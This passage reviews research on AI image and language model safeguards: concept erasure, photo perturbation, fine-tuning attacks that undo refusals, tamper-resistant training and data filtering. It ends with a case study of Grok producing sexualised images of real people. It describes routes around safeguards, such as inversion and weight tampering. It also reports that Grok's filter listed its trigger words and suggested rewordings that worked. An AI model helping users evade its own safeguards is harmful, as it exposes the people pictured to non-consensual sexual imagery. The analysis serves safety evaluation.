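Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. If they are right, a model can still draw the forbidden subject after erasure, and the limit holds only until someone finds another way to elicit it. Erased concepts can also return after a little further training, as examined in the fine-tuning experiments, which suggests that they were not fully removed.

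The concept may come from inversion rather than from the model. A flexible enough network might rebuild almost any picture from carefully chosen noise, so recovering a picture would not prove that the model had retained any information specific to its subject. The best evidence against this objection comes from a method that trains the model on pictures.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, use pairs of pictures. One contains the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as the same person in the same pose with clothes on. VisualErase adds noise to the first picture and trains the model to denoise it into the second. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, the noise that the model should predict is

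$$\epsilon_{\text{redirect}} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{edited}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy version of the first picture and $x_{\text{edited}}$ is the edited copy. Suppose a single value is 1.0 in the first picture and 0.2 in the copy, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, and the added noise is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The target is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.1. Subtracting that much noise gives (1.0 − 0.8 × 1.1) / 0.6 = 0.2, the value in the edited copy.

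VisualErase trains this response both with the picture's prompt and with no prompt, and adds a penalty to protect other pictures. Xiang and colleagues tried each kind of training separately on Van Gogh's style. A test that uses inversion and no text recovered the style in 66% of cases after training with the prompt alone, in 2% after training without it, and in none after both. This strongly suggests that earlier methods failed because they trained only the response to words. It also weakens the objection about flexible networks, since a model trained with VisualErase could no longer reproduce the style but drew other subjects almost as well as before.

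The next table gives results for nudity. The prompt column shows the highest success rate among five kinds of attack that search for alternative prompts. STEREO is another method that alternates attacks with erasure.

| Method | Prompts | Learned embedding | Inversion without text | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
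| AdvUnlearn | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO stopped almost all prompts from producing nudity, yet inversion recovered it about as often as from the unmodified model. The evidence clearly favours the explanation that these methods block prompts without removing the model's ability to generate nudity. The rates are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Xiang and colleagues use a different judge, which counts only recognisable explicit nudity. They chose it because the usual detector often flagged censored or harmless pictures.

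It is harder to say what VisualErase has removed. The inversion percentages are consistent with a test of 118 pictures, and a method with a true failure rate of 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Members of the same team also designed the inversion test, so an independent test would be more convincing. The trained model sometimes drew clothes over the body and sometimes produced a blur, so the training may itself be a redirection that another kind of input could avoid. The unmodified model can draw nudity but scored only 3.5% on the learned-embedding test, so a low score on one test doesn't prove that the ability has gone.

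VisualErase also lacks one of ESD's advantages, because it needs pictures that contain the concept. Xiang and colleagues used 109 pairs for nudity. For CSAM, the legal obstacle to using such pictures would return.

They also erased Taylor Swift's likeness, using 50 pairs. Inversion recovered it in 6% of cases, compared with 94% for STEREO. Erasing a celebrity from a text-to-image generator makes sense because the model has learned her face from its training data. It does little to protect a private person whose face is in an uploaded photograph, and no developer could erase everyone. Erasing nudity itself would be useful against non-consensual intimate imagery, but it would also stop permitted work such as medical illustration and figure drawing, so this limit overblocks in the same way as a rule that ignores consent.

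### Protecting the photograph itself

PhotoGuard, a 2023 method, adds a faint pattern to a photograph so that an AI editor encodes it incorrectly. Gandikota and colleagues explain that such a pattern can make a model confuse the protected picture with an unrelated one. If the editor starts from the wrong encoding, its output should no longer look like a convincing edit of the original.

Write $x$ for the photograph, $E$ for the editor's encoder, $\delta$ for the added pattern and $z$ for the encoding of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. The owner's software solves

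$$\min_\delta\; \lVert E(x+\delta) - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. The software computes how each pixel affects the encoding, nudges every pixel in the useful direction, and repeats these steps without exceeding $\varepsilon$.

Small changes to pixels can have a large effect on an encoder's output. Suppose an encoder takes four pixel values, adds the first and third, and subtracts the second and fourth. For a flat grey patch with every value at 120, the encoding is 0. If each value can change by at most 4, the strongest pattern is (+4, −4, +4, −4), which raises the encoding to 16. Each pixel changes by only about 3%, but the four changes add up. A photograph has millions of pixel values, so the combined effect can be much larger.

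The same example shows how ordinary processing can undo the protection. If a website halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, (124, 116, 124, 116) becomes (120, 120), and the pattern is gone. Real patterns are less regular, so some of their effect may survive. But the protection has to consist of detail that people don't notice, and compression and resizing tend to discard fine detail of that kind. Many websites resize or compress pictures on upload, so the pattern can be lost without anyone trying to remove it.

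Switching to another editor can weaken the protection just as much. Suppose the other editor's encoder adds the first two values and subtracts the last two, so the pattern changes its output by 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0. The owner could design a pattern for both encoders, such as (+4, 0, 0, −4), but this changes each output by only 8, half the first pattern's effect on its intended encoder. Real encoders have more in common than these two, so a pattern designed for one may partly work on another. Still, each additional encoder or processing step the owner tries to cover further limits the choice of pattern.

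A pattern designed for one encoder may also fail to mislead the vision-language model in an editor like *VIBE*. The owner has to choose the pattern before publishing the picture, so someone who wants to misuse it can wait for a better editor. Updating the pattern later does not protect copies others have already saved, or pictures published without any pattern.

A success rate measured on the original file, with the encoder used to design the pattern, is therefore close to a best case. A more useful test would compress and resize protected photographs as common websites do, then try to alter them with editors released after the pattern was designed. It would also count an edit as successful if it was convincing enough to harm the person shown, even with visible flaws. Someone who relies on the pattern cannot tell when it has stopped working, so a weak one could be worse than none if it leads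 them to publish a picture they would otherwise have kept private.

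## Experiments on fine-tuning

The erasure tests described above did not change the weights after the erasure. In practice, people often train finished models further, mostly for ordinary reasons such as teaching an image generator a company's house style. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, and some developers offer it as a service for models whose weights they keep secret. Limits that depend on the weights may not survive this training, even if the new data are harmless.

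### Why further training weakens a limit

A model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a large collection of text or pictures. Refusal training and concept erasure come later and change the weights comparatively little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Jain et al. that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. Removing the wrapper takes much less training than teaching the model the ability from scratch.

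Suppose a model has two weights, and the first determines how strongly it draws a forbidden subject. Pre-training leaves the weights at (2, 1), and erasure changes them to (0, 1). A customer then trains the model on harmless pictures, none of which show that subject, and each step adds (0.1, 0.3). After ten steps the weights are (1, 4), so the model has regained half its ability to draw the subject. The first weight rose because it also helps to draw something in the new pictures. If each step had added (0, 0.3), the first weight would have stayed at 0.

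Refusals can also fade because ordinary fine-tuning data train a model to do what the user asks and include few examples of declining.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned an open-weight language model from Meta and a hosted one from OpenAI. They found that training on a few harmful examples largely removed the models' refusals, and that training on common harmless datasets also weakened them, though less. Both models are now old, but later safeguards have proved fragile too. O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo even safeguards designed to resist it.

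### Erased concepts that return

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested whether harmless fine-tuning reverses concept erasure in image models. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then trained the resulting models on ordinary pictures from the same broad category as the erased content. For instance, they trained a model that had lost 100 celebrities on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often classifiers found the erased content before and after this training, for five of the methods. The unsafe content included violence, hate and self-harm.

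| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After fine-tuning, ESD and EraseDiff lost almost all of their erasure of objects. UCE was by far the most stable, possibly because it calculates its change to the weights directly instead of training the model. But its stability on unsafe content means little, because it had hardly erased that content. Weng and colleagues also recovered objects from UCE more than 90% of the time by starting from a picture, so erasure can survive fine-tuning even when the model can still generate the erased objects.

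After fine-tuning, some erased objects also appeared when nobody had asked for them. For example, a request for an aeroplane sometimes produced a car, which the researchers had erased. Four of the seven methods had this fault in at least one test. It would be especially troubling in an editor, because a user might make an innocent request and receive forbidden content.

The training pictures were harmless but related to what the researchers had erased. Drawing some celebrities probably uses many of the same weights as drawing others, so training on landscapes might do less damage. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used standard academic benchmarks and that more research is needed on how much the effect matters in real products.

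They also analyse a simplified diffusion model whose prediction is a linear function of the noisy picture. Fine-tuning changes the weights in certain directions, and the erased concept occupies directions of its own. If the erasure was initially perfect, their lower bound on how far fine-tuning moves the weights back into the erased directions is

$$\text{change} \;\geq\; \frac{2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\bar\alpha_t\,\lambda + (1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

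Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new pictures along the erased directions. As before, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise increases. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 2, the change is at least 0.2 / 1.75, or about 0.11. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, it is at least 0.2 / 0.325, or about 0.62. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect when the new pictures vary little along the erased directions, because little then holds those weights in place.

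The researchers conclude that any overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the erased concept makes some return of the concept inevitable. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap among those directions. If one direction has no overlap with the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula does not guarantee any return. The theorem also assumes a linear model, which real image models are not, so the table is better evidence than the theorem.

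### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

In the OpenAI service that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested in 2023, customers uploaded examples and OpenAI trained the model on its own machines. Customers could use the tuned model but never received its weights. This lets a developer screen the examples, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and keep filters running outside the model.

Screening fine-tuning data can catch openly harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with no explicitly harmful content could still remove a model's refusals. Screening also cannot prevent the accidental damage from harmless data, because that data contains nothing to flag.

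An image service also has a consent problem. A customer might use twenty ordinary photographs of a woman to train a model to reproduce her likeness without her agreement. The customer may not need to upload a photograph of her again, so an input filter would have less evidence that later requests concerned a real person. The service could ask for her recorded consent, as Sora 2 did, before training on the photographs.

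To guard against accidental damage, testing the tuned model is more useful than screening, because it measures the damage directly. A small test can still miss rare failures, and Qi and colleagues warn that someone could hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger, where an ordinary test would probably miss it.

Fine-tuning doesn't change a filter outside the model, but it can give the filter much more to catch. Suppose the original model draws a forbidden picture in 5% of attempts and an output classifier misses 4% of these, so that 0.2% of attempts succeed. If fine-tuning raises the 5% to 90% and the classifier still misses 4%, then 3.6% of attempts succeed, 18 times as many. The classifier may also do worse if the tuned model's pictures look unlike those the classifier was trained on. A developer should therefore test the filters again with the tuned model.

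### When anyone can download the weights

None of these measures restricts people who run the model themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that developers cannot apply access rules to weights that are already public, or control the inputs and outputs of someone else's copy. They also cannot recall downloaded copies.

The toolkit measures how dangerous a model is before and after its safeguards are removed. Its creators found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing this comprehensively. Such testing matters because the original model's refusal rate applies only when users leave the safeguards in place.

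The remaining safeguards are those in the weights. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives later changes to the weights. Complete resistance is unrealistic, since someone with enough money and data could train a new model. A developer can only hope to make removal expensive enough to deter most people.

### Training against simulated tampering

AdvUnlearn prepares a model for attackers who change the prompt, while other methods prepare it for attackers who change the weights. These methods use two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard still works after that fine-tuning.

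Suppose a model has one weight and is harmful whenever that weight is below 4. Ordinary safety training might stop at 5, where the model is safe. An attacker whose training can lower the weight by 3 would then bring it to 2 and make the model harmful. The outer loop checks the weight after this attack and raises the starting point to 7, so that the attack ends at 4 and the model stays safe. But someone who trains for twice as long can lower the weight by 6, to 1, which makes the model harmful again.

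Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, apply this idea to image models. PhotoGuard leaves the work of protection to the owner of each photograph, whereas IMMA gives it to the developer. With simplified notation, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; L_A(x_I, c;\theta,\phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; L_A(x_A, c;\theta,\phi)$$

$L_A$ is the error that a particular fine-tuning method is meant to reduce, and $c$ is the concept that the developer wants to keep out. The inner loop finds $\phi^*$, the values that an attacker would get by training on the pictures $x_A$. The outer loop changes the original weights $\theta$ to maximize the attacker's error on other pictures, $x_I$. Zheng and Yeh use only one training step in the inner loop to save computing time.

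The IMMA paper describes tests on models from which eight artistic styles and ten kinds of object had been erased, and also tests of whether IMMA could prevent models from learning new concepts. It reports that IMMA made three common methods of adapting a model less effective while the model remained usable. The main measure compares pictures from protected and unprotected models after the same further training. If the unprotected model's pictures score 0.8 for similarity to the concept and the protected model's score 0.6, the gap is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 25%. This percentage doesn't show how many of the protected model's pictures could still do harm, because a poorer likeness can still be recognisable.

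IMMA also needs pictures of whatever the developer wants to keep out, so it shares VisualErase's difficulties with CSAM and with private people.

TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applies the same idea to language models. It minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

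In the first term, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over several kinds of attack. The second term penalises damage to ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the two terms.

When Tamirisa and colleagues chose $L_{\text{TR}}$ to make the attacker's error as large as possible, as IMMA does, the model learned to make it enormous only for the first few steps of an attack. They got better results with an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded the model for spreading probability evenly across possible words after an attack.

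Researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Random guessing would get 25% right. The table shows average accuracy after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. RMU is an older method of removing knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
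|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU but lowered general-knowledge scores by nearly 11 points on average. Successful attacks can be hard to see in an average. If 22 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and four restored it to 70%, the average would be only about 34%, and attackers would share the four that worked. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR's resistance varied with the fine-tuning method.

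The results for refusals are more relevant to hard limits and much weaker. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on models trained with TAR, compared with 72.5% on models given ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues show that TAR can keep a body of knowledge suppressed under many attacks, but they do not show that it can make a model keep refusing.

### When other researchers repeated the attacks

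Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested models that TAR's developers had released. They repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The original study had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

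The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not wrong, but a single run had made the defence look stronger than it was. Nobody can limit how many times an attacker tries on downloaded weights, so an attack that works only some of the time is enough.

The same weakness appeared in RepNoise, a method that tries to replace a model's internal representations of harmful text with noise. Both defences also became less reliable when the researchers used standard training software or made small changes to the attack. One version of TAR had not lost the knowledge it was supposed to remove. It scored about 25% in the usual test but over 45% when the researchers presented the same questions in a chat format.

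TAR's developers released a second version that fixed this problem, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Protecting one subject had also apparently weakened refusals in others, since on one test of general harmful requests it complied 32.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% before.

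According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the original TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later revision, which cites their re-evaluation, claims resistance to only hundreds of steps. The results in the table come from the revision and may describe different models from those Qi, Wei and colleagues tested, but such a large reduction in the claim is still informative.

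Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to rating a safe as able to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Open-weight models are harder to protect because a burglar has limited time, whereas a person with a copy of a model can keep working on it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which classifies fifteen defences, similarly points out that the attacker alone decides how much fine-tuning to do. Its subtitle indicates that such defences erode as the training continues.

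Newer benchmarks try to test safeguards more thoroughly. *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight language models under nine kinds of tampering, both deliberate and accidental. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout fine-tuning and condenses the results into one score. Testing only at the start and the end would not distinguish a safeguard that failed after 10 steps from one that lasted for 900. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even this testing is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without training it.

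### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

If safeguards added after pre-training only hide what a model has learned, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the forbidden material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text.

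Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed this check. In the full version of the filter, a trained classifier assessed the flagged documents and removed those it classified as relevant to biological threats. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

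Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the forbidden subject, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models.

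This is much stronger evidence of tamper resistance than the results for TAR, but 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that more steps would add little to the cost, but argue that obtaining good training data is harder, noting that the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

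That argument is plausible for specialised biology but much weaker for nudity. Adult images are easy to find, so someone restoring an image model's ability to draw nudes would not have to pay experts to create the data. The cost of attacking larger models is also uncertain. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with a model's size.

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about the forbidden subject when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

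An image editor always works with material the user supplies. As with erasure, removing a person's likeness would therefore do little to protect an uploaded photograph of her, but filtering out nudity could still help.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of limit. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Drawing a nude does not fit neatly into either group, because it requires visual knowledge, much of which a model might assemble from swimwear, sculpture and medical pictures.

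The authors list other limits. They tested only small, text-only models that were less capable than others of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. They measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, and stronger attacks than theirs may exist. They also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about the subject to the training data, but found no convincing benefit.

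O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee et al. (2025), which reached similar conclusions with other language models, although those models had at most 500 million weights and the attacks lasted no more than 500 steps. The comparison of the image models Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 is less encouraging, since filtering reduced the number of nude pictures by only about half, and the comparison used prompts alone. A closer equivalent of *Deep Ignorance* would train two image models that differed only in whether their data was filtered, and measure how much fine-tuning each needed before it produced the forbidden pictures.

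## How limits have held in public use

Unlike in an experiment, where the researcher knows how many requests were sent, only the company knows how many a public product receives, and they come from millions of people with their own purposes. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, the social network xAI also owns. Around New Year 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people, and outsiders could measure the scale because one version of it posted its results in public.

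### How the rules for Grok changed

Users on X can tag Grok's account and ask it to change somebody's photograph, and Grok will post the edited picture publicly, where the person in it can see it. Grok also has a standalone app and a website, where only the user sees the result. xAI used a "spicy mode" for explicit content as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The account and the app had different limits, so a fix to one often left the other unchanged.

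X introduced one-click photo editing on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The article links the increase to Musk's posts, but the launch of the editing feature two days earlier probably explains part of it.

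X first restricted who could use the feature rather than which edits it would make. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), it limited image creation through the account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but people without a subscription could still edit pictures, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The app and website also stayed open to everyone. Virginia, which sued over Grok in November 2026, alleges that the restriction raised X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases by 18% in a single day, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

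On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to paying subscribers too, DW reported. X also announced a geoblock to stop users from generating such pictures where they are illegal.

As written, the rule for the account is a hard limit, while the geoblock is closer to a default, because the same person can send the same photograph and instruction from two countries and be refused in only one. A geoblock may be enough to comply with local law, but it doesn't protect a woman in a country with a strict law when the user is somewhere the block doesn't apply.

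### How many pictures there were

Three groups sampled what the account posted. The largest estimate, from the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for women only. The earliest study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on 5 January, before X had announced any restriction.

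| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | A sexualised picture of anyone | A sexualised picture of a woman | A person in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | – |

The results agree more closely than their headline numbers do. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost 2 million of the centre's 3 million pictures showed women, close to the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues found over a slightly shorter period. AI Forensics reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Multiplying 53% by 81% gives about 43%, close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues. Because the three groups used different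 samples and definitions, this agreement makes a large error in any one result unlikely.

The centre's figure of 3,002,712 is less exact than it looks. The centre classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly drawn images as sexualised, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. With a sample of this size, chance would move the estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. Classification errors matter much more. The centre sorted the images with an AI tool, and El Español's *Grok habría generado 3 millones de fotos sexualizadas de mujeres* (2026) gives its accuracy as 95%. If that means the tool classified 95% of the images correctly, it got about 1,000 of the 20,000 wrong. The true total would be about 2.8 million if all the errors were false alarms, and about 3.2 million if all were misses.

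The estimate for children rests on far fewer pictures. The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. For this estimate, the AI tool only flagged possible images, and people then checked that the person shown was clearly under 18. This check would have excluded many older teenagers, and reviewers never saw any child the tool missed, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

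The definition of "sexualised" is the larger problem. It covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or with sexual fluids on them, but also people in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothes, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The centre did not look at the instructions or the original photographs, and it acknowledged that it therefore could not tell edited pictures from invented ones. Nor could it tell whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. The figure of 3 million is an upper bound on the number of intimate images of real people that Grok posted without their consent in those eleven days. The true number is unknown, but the sample included pictures of many public figures, such as Sweden's deputy prime minister, and of a schoolgirl whose selfie someone had changed to show her in a bikini.

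Some later accounts omit these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. The centre's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The centre took steps to avoid viewing abuse material.

Until 14 January, X had not announced any limit on putting adults in revealing clothing, so most of the 3 million pictures show what people request when there are few restrictions, rather than failures of a hard limit. The pictures of children are better evidence that a limit failed, because X claimed to have zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still on the network, at least a week after Grok had posted them.

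### What people could still do after the fix

Journalists began testing the new rule the day X announced it. Grok had started to censor the most obvious requests, but reporters with a free account still got the app to produce revealing pictures of a person in a bikini, according to an article carried by techyes. Others reported much the same to TechSpot (2026) and The Washington Times (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026) reports that, two days later, Reuters found that Grok no longer posted such pictures publicly but still made them privately on request.

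By 22 January, the account on X had improved. Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is a milder form of the weakness to rewording found in the experiments. A rule about "revealing clothing" requires a judgement on every garment, and the safeguard seems to block bikinis, the example in X's announcement, more reliably than revealing clothing in general. Arguably, a one-piece swimsuit is not revealing and the account was applying the rule correctly. But a stricter reading of "revealing" would not solve the whole problem, because a person who wants to humiliate a colleague can do it with a leotard. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

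In a second Reuters test, in early February, Grok continued to produce sexualised pictures of people even when users told it that those people had not consented, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). These requests were easier to judge than most because users stated that consent was missing, which a photograph does not show, so Grok's failure cannot be blamed on missing information. However, refusing such requests would stop only users who admit the lack of consent, and they could leave the admission out next time.

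The most recent test comes from Virginia's lawsuit, filed on 23 November 2026. It alleges that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images, without asking about consent, when state investigators tried it shortly before the filing. According to the complaint, when a filter blocked a request, Grok's reply listed the words that had triggered it and suggested other wording, which then worked. The company had not publicly answered the complaint when Fox 5 DC reported it. Grok's explanation of the block may have been wrong, as chatbots' explanations can be, but that hardly matters if the suggested wording worked.

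This is a fault in how the layers interact. A filter that checks the instruction is weaker when the language model beside it helps the user rephrase. Developers have good reason to explain refusals, since a person whose harmless request is blocked needs to know what to change. But the explanation could name the rule ("no sexual images of real people") without naming the words that set off the filter, and the model could decline to rewrite a request the filter has just refused.

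Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, gives a more favourable account of the standalone service. It wrote in an October 2026 update that the company had restricted the service at the time of the January investigation, to block people from generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing attire. This is hard to reconcile with what Conger and colleagues found on 22 January. The restriction may have come later that month, applied only in Britain, or worked poorly. Ofcom describes the restriction but does not report any test of it, so the journalists' results are better evidence of what users could do.

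Each of these tests found that the limit could fail, which refutes any claim that it never does. The tests are less useful for estimating how often it fails in normal use, because the testers chose requests to find weaknesses. Other companies' repairs have also left gaps. The BBC reported in June 2026 that researchers found new ones after OpenAI patched an image safeguard.

### How the company answered

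Musk first blamed users, promising "consequences" for people who made illegal content with Grok, according to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). In January he also wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok ("Literally zero"), and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately.

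The denial covers only nakedness, so it is not directly contradicted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of 101 images, which included children in swimwear and underwear. The explanation about hacking is much weaker, because few of the users behind the surge can have needed any special technique. Some users do work hard to defeat safeguards, but the surge followed the launch of a one-click feature on a public network, and Grok posted thousands of the resulting images an hour.

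The states that sued put more weight on choices the company made. Virginia's complaint alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the restrictions on image and video generation, and that the safety team had two or three people before the image generator's launch. It also alleges that X laid off about half the engineers working on trust and safety in November 2025. Vergnolle similarly concludes that the company removed its guardrails or never built them. If this is right, the case is good evidence of the harm a product can do when its developer leaves out safeguards, though not much evidence of how well careful safeguards work.

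The complaint also describes a failure in reporting. Between September and December 2025, xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 135,000 reports of suspected online child exploitation. According to Virginia, police initially could not use over 90% of them because xAI left out basic information about the user and location until the centre intervened. A large number of reports can therefore mislead people about how well a safeguard works.

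SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. It has sued at least two people in the United States, alleging that they used Grok to create CSAM. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing SpaceX over sexualised images of her that Grok users generated, and the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. On the day Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X said that the users had broken its terms and that it continually tests and adjusts its safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

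### Where the investigations stand

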